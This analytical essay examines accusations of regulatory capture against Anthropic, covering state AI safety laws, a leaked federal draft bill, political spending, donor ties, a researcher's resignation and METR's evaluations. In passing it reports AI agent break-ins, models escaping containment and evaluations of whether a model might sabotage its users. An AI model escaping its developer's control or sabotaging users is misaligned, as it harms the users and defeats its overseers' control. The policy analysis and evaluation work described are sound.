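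The claim that companies deliberately treat lawful and violent critics alike would need better evidence, such as internal messages, or lobbyists who cited the attack when they asked legislators not to meet PauseAI. Public statements show that an executive who has just had a firebomb thrown at his home does not always distinguish between the two. This is less sinister than a deliberate strategy, but it may harm the lawful groups as much.

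## Who gains from the rules that safety-minded developers ask for

The charge of regulatory capture, which David Sacks and others have made against Anthropic, also depends on what a company intends. Outsiders have more evidence here, because bills, amendments and campaign donations leave a public record.

### What would show capture

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss set a demanding test. For them, regulation must have moved the industry's way consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

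1. **An account of the public interest.** It must be specific enough that evidence or argument could prove it wrong.
2. **A shift.** Policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. **A cause.** The industry deliberately worked for the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Showing that a company benefits from a rule doesn't prove regulatory capture. The benefit could be a coincidence, a legislator's mistake or a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. Stigler thought that researchers should work out a regulation's purpose from its effects, but Carpenter and Moss cite the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one.

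A motive doesn't prove capture either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected it to adopt the railways' view. His letter shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof. A leaked memo in which an AI executive looked forward to profiting from a safety law would have the same weakness as evidence.

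Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases, because companies rarely write down that they mean to harm the public. They call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new system, and weak when an industry has made a rule worse but the rule is still better than having no rule. Critics who want to scrap AI safety laws because Anthropic supports them would have to show strong capture.

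### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These developers must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incidents pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

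Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to these large developers.

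The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's RAISE Act now has nearly the same scope as California's SB 53 and exempts academic research at universities. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Large developers must also file a statement with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than both by requiring independent audits.

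| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takes effect** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| **Safety framework and model reports** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year |
| **Protection for whistleblowers** | Yes | No | Yes |

Under Illinois's AI safety law, an auditor checks whether a large developer has complied and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

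The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's official bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law sets no safety standard that models must meet, and it doesn't forbid anyone to publish a model's weights. A company such as Meta can comply with SB 53 and still give its models away, though critics fear that safety rules will protect closed models from open-weight ones.

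### Whether the cost keeps rivals out

Fixed costs, such as the cost of writing a framework, are hardest on small companies. Judging whether they could keep a rival out requires a rough estimate of the cost of compliance.

An analyst at AEI, a free-market think tank, used leading language models to estimate the work needed to comply with the 2025 text of the RAISE Act. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, about one full-time employee. At an assumed $150 an hour, the highest estimate would cost about $420,000. The same analyst has called compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable", and these came from chatbots reading a bill that New York later changed.

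The table uses that figure and a much higher assumed cost of $5 million, which would cover lawyers, extra testing and an outside audit. The revenues are also assumed. The start-up is too small to count as a large developer, and its models fall below the 10^26 threshold.

| | Giant | Just above the threshold | Exempt start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annual revenue (assumed)** | $60 billion | $510 million | $50 million |
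| **Cost of $420,000, as a share of revenue** | 0.0007% | 0.08% | 0% |
| **Cost of $5 million, as a share of revenue** | 0.008% | 1% | 0% |
| **Cost of $5 million if nobody were exempt** | 0.008% | 1% | 10% |

The critics are right that the burden is uneven. As a share of revenue, the company just above the threshold spends about 118 times as much as the giant. Without the exemption, a $5 million cost could ruin the start-up.

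But a company in the middle column has much larger costs than compliance. Suppose a rented chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour, both assumed figures. Reaching 10^26 operations would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost about $83 million, excluding researchers' pay. Even the higher compliance figure is only 6% of that, so a company with the money to train a frontier model can also afford to describe how it tests it.

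Brookings reports a worry that companies will hold down their revenue or restructure to stay below the $500 million threshold. If crossing it costs $5 million a year and a company keeps 20% of its revenue as profit, the company needs another $25 million in sales to cover that cost. A few companies might delay a contract for that reason, but those delays would hardly protect Anthropic from competition.

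An established developer that wanted to keep out smaller competitors would also have wanted a low threshold. Legislators instead raised SB 53's threshold from $100 million to $500 million before passing it. In the law's findings, they wrote that it should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

The critics have a better argument, which is that the law costs some companies much less than others. California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring everyone to publish one costs Anthropic little and a less careful rival more. The economist Kip Viscusi made a similar point about American limits on cotton dust. Once the large textile firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and he presumed that they liked the barrier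 to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the firms could equally have stopped because of inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support for the limits. In California, the rivals that bear the extra cost also have at least half a billion dollars in revenue, so the law could burden them without keeping them out of the market.

These calculations apply to disclosure laws. The approval process that Sacks attacked could hurt a rival much more, because a company with one product and little cash might not survive a six-month wait for permission to sell it.

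### How the state laws became weaker

People who study AI policy have long worried more about capture that weakens rules. Before any state had passed a frontier AI law, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts were mostly concerned that industry would bring about no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. The channel of influence they named most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews, was agenda-setting, or steering what policymakers discuss. The interviews record what the experts suspected and can't show that industry had changed any particular law.

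*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, also gives reason to doubt the usual charge of regulatory capture. It observes that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that large ones have more often turned existing rules to their advantage.

The record of SB 53 is much more specific than the interviews. The Assembly committee had approved an earlier version by 10 votes to 0, and its later analysis lists how legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm, so a near miss may not count.

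Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it, together with labour and AI safety groups.

This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test. The law itself describes the public interest in its findings, which call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". An outside audit would serve that aim better than a company's description of itself, so dropping the audit was a shift away from it. The official analysis attributes the changes to the bill's opponents, but doesn't identify which company or association asked for which change. Some of the changes may also have saved the bill, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter one, SB 1047, the year before. If he would have vetoed SB 53 with audits in it, the public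 gained from the compromise.

New York's original RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morgan Lewis (2025). While Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it, an industry group called the American Innovators Network signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. It also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the bill, and the ads appeared more than 6 million times, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

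Hochul then pressed legislators to weaken the reporting duties and cut the fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold. A governor might want her state's law to match California's even without being lobbied, since one set of rules is cheaper to follow and enforce. It is therefore an inference that the lobbying led to the weaker law, although both are facts.

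### The bill that Anthropic drafted

Congress could override all three state laws. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress in May 2025 to vote against the federal bill containing the ban on state AI laws. The lobbying annoyed White House officials and helped preserve laws that Anthropic itself would have to obey, so it fits neither kind of capture well.

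In June 2026 Anthropic published a framework for a federal law, which called for preemption to be "surgical", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October Politico reported that the company had been showing a draft bill to congressional offices. Many who had welcomed Anthropic's support for state laws were appalled.

The draft would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators, registered with the department, would periodically assess each developer and its models. Developers could choose and pay their evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

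The government could block a model only through several steps, which Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describe:

1. A model must pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
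2. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
3. An evaluator who finds such a risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
4. The department may then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model. It can't do so itself, and the draft bars every other federal department, agency and officer from doing so.

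In exchange, the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those rules make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and they include the audits that make Illinois's law distinctive.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin thought the draft's preemption of state law and its conditions for blocking a model were worst in combination. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes his reading. The official asking for a suspension would have to show in detail why nothing else could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not have to defer to the official's judgement, and would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The draft also appeared to stop states from enforcing their own laws or court orders to suspend a model. Calvin concluded that it would leave Americans less protected than they already were.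 Eight states that are suing OpenAI have asked for such a court order, which would halt its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, asked how anyone could watch the Hugging Face break-in and still think a bill conceived in June was enough. He also held Anthropic to its own framework, which said Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals. He considered the draft weaker than the framework and, on some points, than existing state laws.

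Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was milder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and giving Anthropic credit for writing one at all. He preferred its rules on evaluators' access to information to those in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. But he thought Anthropic's draft gave the government much less power to write detailed rules or shut a model down in an emergency. He also objected that nobody would license the evaluators, so developers could shop for the cheapest and least troublesome one, and evaluators would compete for their business by lowering prices and causing less trouble.

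Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He said the company had shared it with a few offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative language. The draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted, including pacing, because the company was still working out how to turn such new ideas into law. He then answered four criticisms.

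He said that Anthropic still wanted preemption to be narrow and to come only with a strong federal standard. The draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and liability under state common law to the states. Anthropic would revise the draft to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also pointed out that some members of Congress would not vote for a safety law that constrained neither the states nor Washington.

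He argued that the power to block a model was substantial and open to abuse, so a court should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that nobody ever used the power. He compared this to how US law handles urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that a judge can restrain a dangerous workplace before hearing from the employer. He thought a frontier model, which might do irreversible harm, needed at least the same treatment, with the arguments heard afterwards.

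Cimino also said that the new procedure would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. That is hard to reconcile with the reported ban on any other agency suspending a model. Whether the ban or those existing powers prevailed would matter a great deal, because the government had used export controls against Anthropic that summer.

He noted that the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 casualties came from California's law and agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them. The last criticism was that the draft ignored the summer's incidents. He replied that the draft would let a court halt a developer's internal use of a model and would require a report whenever a model broke out of its containment and gained access to outside systems. Mowshowitz remained hostile to the draft but called the power over internal use, which SB 53 does not give California, a big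 improvement.

Some of the critics also offered a motive other than profit. The government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models on 12 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Bullock thought that a company might reasonably limit emergency powers if it expected a hostile president to abuse them. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave nearly the same explanation with less sympathy, saying that Anthropic feared a government that could stop it at a moment's notice more than it feared the danger it warned about.

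Preemption has weakened rules before. Carpenter and Moss describe how federal bank regulators in the 1990s and early 2000s ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks. Anthropic's draft could have a similar effect if Congress passed it unchanged. Nobody disputes that Anthropic wrote the draft, and the company's June framework provides a standard for judging it. But Congress has not adopted the draft and policy has not shifted, so the draft is at most an attempt at capture.

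Like Anthropic, OpenAI wants a federal law. In June it published its own blueprint, which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks only the federal government should regulate AI, while Anthropic has supported state laws. The leaked draft narrowed that difference.

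### What the political money went to

The two camps also competed to influence who was elected to Congress. They used super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections if they operate independently of the candidates.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. Greg Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million in September, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

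Public First, set up to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026, explaining that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". Anthropic later gave more, and Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the nonprofit's total at $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that its money could not go to elections, and that Amodei separately gave the super PAC network $1 million of his own. Anthropic's money could still help campaigns indirectly, because a group that uses it to pay for lobbying can spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

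Both sides' fundraising totals can be misleading. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). In July the tracker Citation Needed found $75.8 million in Leading the Future's three super PACs. The gap may include pledges and money held by an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

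AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count Stan cited two days after the vote. By late June, the groups that favour regulation had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million, Fortune reported. The side that Anthropic supports spent more in the primaries, although the companies' critics often describe a small safety lobby facing a rich industry.

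Much of that money went to the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act in its final form. It opposed Bores, who wrote a stricter version, largely because he had pushed for that version, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

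By autumn the industry's money had become a liability. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics, and Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

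Public First's spending would fit capture by strengthening rules if it had led to a law that burdened Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but so far it has not. Four months after Public First spent $15 million on Bores, he was among the fiercest critics of Anthropic's bill, which weakens the case that the money was meant to produce obedient legislators.

### Which charge the evidence fits

| Evidence | What it fits | What is missing |
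|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs weigh more on a company just above $500 million than on a giant | Capture by strengthening, weakly | Harm to the public, or a rival that the cost kept out |
| The laws exempt small companies and let developers publish weights | Neither | |
| California dropped audits from SB 53 and cut its fines | Capture by weakening | Who asked for which change, and whether a stricter bill would have become law |
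| New York cut the fines and reporting duties in the RAISE Act | Capture by weakening | Proof that lobbying moved the governor |
| Anthropic lobbied against preemption in 2025 | Neither | |
| Anthropic's draft would override state rules and make models hard to block | An attempt at weakening, with some stronger duties | A change in the law |
| Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against Bores | An attempt at weakening | A change in the law |
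| Public First spent $15 million for Bores | Neither so far | A rule that favours Anthropic over its rivals |

The best-documented cases, in California and New York, look like weak capture, if they are capture at all. Both states still require more of developers than they did before, and the laws barely affect small competitors. If a law has lost its audit requirement, the remedy is to restore it, as Illinois did within a year. Repealing SB 53 would give the trade groups that opposed it more than they got from the amendments.

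## How independent safety organisations are of developers

Illinois's ban on financial ties covers only a developer and its auditor, but David Sacks and other critics think a wider set of ties matters. They say a few wealthy investors own part of Anthropic, fund the nonprofits that campaign for AI laws, and support the experts who would advise a regulator. Most of these ties exist, but the critics have not shown that anyone uses them to make the nonprofits work for Anthropic. Some are close enough to affect people's judgement unintentionally.

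### Investors who also fund safety groups

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were among Anthropic's first investors and are major donors to AI safety. According to Anthropic's announcement of May 2021, Tallinn led its first funding round and Moskovitz was one of several participants. Erick Erickson wrongly says in his Townhall column that Moskovitz led it. *Follow the Power*, a defence of Sacks by the newsletter writer amuse, also names Tallinn as the leader and puts the round at $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, later convicted of fraud, led a much larger round in 2022, as Wilcox (2026) points out in an opinion piece against Anthropic.

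Moskovitz gives through his foundation, Good Ventures, and through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Tallinn directs money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to amuse, the fund's recommendations for 2025 included $516,000 for Encode, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo leads.

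An investor could have a strong financial reason to make such grants. If Anthropic is worth $1.7 trillion, a hypothetical 1% stake is worth $17 billion. A law that raised the company's value by 0.1% would add $17 million to the value of that stake, more than 30 times the grant to Encode.

The two donors' history of giving makes that motive less likely. Tallinn helped to found the Future of Life Institute in 2014, seven years before he invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy was paying for AI safety work by 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million. Neither man can have taken up the cause to protect his Anthropic shares, which did not yet exist. Some of the groups closest to them also act against Anthropic's interests. The Future of Life Institute funds PauseAI, which wants to stop Anthropic from training its next model. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was a leading critic of the bill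 that Anthropic drafted. Even amuse concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone to promote a post.

The donors also have doubts. In the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, one early funder, apparently Tallinn, denied that Anthropic would have struggled to start without the two men's money. He added that people in the fund's grant rounds often discuss whether such spending does more good than harm.

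### Staff who move between nonprofits, developers and government

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, he was engaged to her and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy disclosed the 2017 ties on the page announcing the grant.

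Paul Christiano has worked in even more parts of the field. He led alignment research at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit in which METR began. He was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and later worked at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. His career doesn't fit the claim that the network is run for Anthropic's benefit, since he now helps govern its main competitor. But it shows how few people hold the senior posts in this field, and how often people at evaluators, regulators and developers have worked together.

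Developers also hire officials. Wilcox names Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, who worked for the Biden administration before joining Anthropic. In Britain, Matt Clifford took a full-time job at Anthropic while he chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research. After people criticised the possible conflicts of interest, he said he would step down as chair, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

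Donors have also paid for staff inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy funded, was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Two months later it reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies had paid for AI fellows in the Senate through a scientific association. A fellow can give an office expertise it could not otherwise afford, and the office still decides what to do with the advice. But funders, whether companies that want light regulation or donors who want strict rules, gain influence by helping to decide which kinds of expert are available for free.

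Wilcox extends the charge to journalism. Moskovitz's philanthropy helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at publications including the Guardian and Fast Company. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter that covers the AI protest groups closely. This funding is a reason to check whether a story leaves out facts awkward for the donor, though it does not make a fellow's story false.

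### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then for a few months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". He urged researchers at the labs to consider whether to keep their heads down or call for different conditions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

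The thread drew more than 170 million views, and a senator cited it within 15 hours. Fortune (2026) observed that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and attributed the different response to reach and a more receptive public. The summer's break-ins by AI agents had probably helped make the public more receptive.

Two current Anthropic employees then supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within a decade, although he considered the risk from current models low. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. According to City AM, Anthropic's spokesperson replied to Coxon that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open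 about the risks. The company also repeated its support for a lawful and verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models.

Within a day, conservative commentators were calling Coxon's resignation an operation. The Daily Wire said there was "no question about it", but also that people should take his concerns seriously. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) gathered much of the evidence, including research by Parker Thayer, an investigator at the conservative Capital Research Center. Two weeks later, the news site Pirate Wires reported that the communications firm DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon.

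| Claim | What reporting established | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper knew in advance | The Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before his post | Whether anyone but Coxon arranged it |
| Safety groups spread the post | Calvin, Kokotajlo and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network shared it within 15 minutes | Who had asked them to |
| A publicity firm helped him | DEY. sent an email on 9 September to book an interview for him | Whether it worked with him before he posted |
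| Anthropic's investors paid him | Good Ventures gave him a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 | Whether he received any money for resigning |
| The response was artificial | 76% of 3,500 reposting accounts in Thayer's sample were foreign | Whether that is unusual, as most X users live outside the United States |

The evidence linking the reposts to Tallinn's money is incomplete. The grant that amuse lists went to the AI Policy Institute, while Wildeford works for the similarly named AI Policy Network. Coxon also gave a simpler explanation for the early reposts when he told the Washington Post that he had gathered about 10 people in a group chat to help spread the message, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). People who care about AI risk would not need a donor's instructions to share such a post.

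Coxon's denials are harder to defend. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered, "Not at all." DEY. was trying to book an interview for him that day, and two people with direct knowledge told Pirate Wires that the firm was working with him. If they were right, his answer was false or at best careless. He told the Washington Post, more narrowly, that he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before posting it. Althouse (2026), in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs*, noted that this did not cover individuals or anything he did afterwards. RedState adds that DEY. had booked interviews for Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. That suggests the firm knew about the announcement in advance, but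 not that Coxon had hired it.

Getting professional publicity help is weak evidence of insincerity, because a sincere person with a frightening message also wants people to hear it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sceptic starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that Coxon does not believe what he wrote, and that 90% of insincere resigners and 60% of sincere ones would get such help. Learning that he had help should raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 14%. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All' Worked With PR Firm* also distinguishes getting help from being insincere, noting that Pirate Wires had not shown the warnings to be fabricated. A false denial that he had help would be stronger evidence that Coxon was not candid about publicity than that he did not believe in the danger.

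His finances also count against the idea that he was acting for Anthropic. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left the company after four months, two months before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value. One critic argued from a conference photograph that he had worked there for less than two months, but he would have forfeited the shares in that case too. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor that could profit from damage to Anthropic, but his post attacked OpenAI as well.

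Some observers saw Hubinger's support as calculated "fear marketing" ahead of Anthropic's share sale, but a company that wanted to advertise its models' power had safer ways to do it than having a former employee urge researchers to reconsider working there. Coxon's own motives also matter less given the statements by Hubinger and Marks. He had written that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, and two of those people publicly said they believed this.

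Sacks made a better point when he asked what Coxon had revealed. The label "whistleblower" suggests evidence of hidden wrongdoing, and Coxon presented none. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet," and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His warning was a forecast of what competition would do to the labs.

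### METR, an evaluator that depends on access

Amodei named METR, a California nonprofit, as the sort of evaluator that should have staff inside Anthropic. Sacks replied that METR was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff".

METR has said on its website that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free access to models and computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists. Naming the pool does not identify the donors, so readers cannot use this disclosure to confirm or refute what Sacks said about investors. METR's staff ties are easier to confirm, and they are with OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

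METR depends on developers mainly for information. For its first review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received the redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further private evidence in writing and in conversation. METR and Anthropic each revised their documents several times as a result. METR learned more than an outsider could from the published report, and it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by the models was very low. But a reviewer that helps improve a report is judging something it has partly shaped, and it has reason to stay on good terms with the company if it wants to see the next report.

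METR has nevertheless published criticism of Anthropic. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the people using it, and assessed what Anthropic proposed to withhold from the public. Two months later, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risk from AI that automates research, and concluded that the company's report did "not adequately support" them. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the models. METR thought the survey was not very informative because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also found that people give poorly calibrated answers to such surveys. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

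On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. In a separate review the same month, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

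Five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in an amended share sale document that it had met its own policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The company therefore accepted the practical consequence of METR's finding, but did not fully agree with the finding itself.

Readers could not check that finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, but a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could also give it. An evaluator can help by saying publicly whether the hidden material supports the company's conclusion and whether the redactions are justified. METR does this in some reviews. In its *Updated Review of "Risks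 from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where private evidence had informed its conclusions, but did not examine whether Anthropic had been right to leave that evidence out.

Critical findings are good evidence that METR doesn't say whatever Anthropic wants, but weaker evidence that it is fully independent, because an evaluator can criticise a company's reasoning and still endorse the conclusion the company cares about. According to Mowshowitz, one METR review in the autumn questioned the method of an Anthropic risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. It is also unclear which findings hurt a developer. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, some investors may have read the doubled rate of progress as good news.

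A stricter test of METR's independence would be a report that led Anthropic to refuse METR access to its next model. Publishing it would show that METR was willing to lose access, but METR, by then the field's most independent evaluator, would know less about the models and might become one of the worst informed.

### The letter against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a short public letter called the MisAnthropic Statement. According to Exame (2026), the letter says that Anthropic is not a safe AI company. It accuses Anthropic of competing to build superintelligence first, through recursive self-improvement, despite warning that the technology could escape human control and concentrate power. It also accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public while weakening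 its commitments and backing rules that would benefit it.

The signatories agree on little else. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Nate Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, and George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving company, want AI to advance faster. Other signatories include Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the lawyer Laurence Tribe, the economist Oliver Hart, the physicist Sheldon Glashow and the novelist Joanne Harris.

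The letter is hard to reconcile with the claim that these groups form a single network serving Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, which distributes Moskovitz's money, gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022, and Tallinn co-founded the institute that Tegmark leads. If these investors controlled the groups they fund in order to protect Anthropic, they would hardly have let the groups attack the company's main selling point just before its share sale. Anyone who calls the letter a decoy could explain away anything else the groups did in the same way.

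Some of the letter's supporters have interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, became a safety adviser to xAI in 2023 for a salary of one dollar. Mary Rasenberger leads the Authors Guild, which has fought AI companies over the use of books. As with Tallinn's ties, readers should know about these and then judge the letter's claims on the evidence.

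That evidence is mixed. The Center said that Anthropic had resisted California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and the AEGIS Act. Exame notes that Anthropic proposed amendments to SB 1047 and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, without formally supporting it. The Center believes that the company supports rules it already meets and resists those that would limit its plans. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that the February change to its scaling policy was not a U-turn. Both sides had made these arguments before, and the letter contained no specific request to investors that might have moved the dispute forward.

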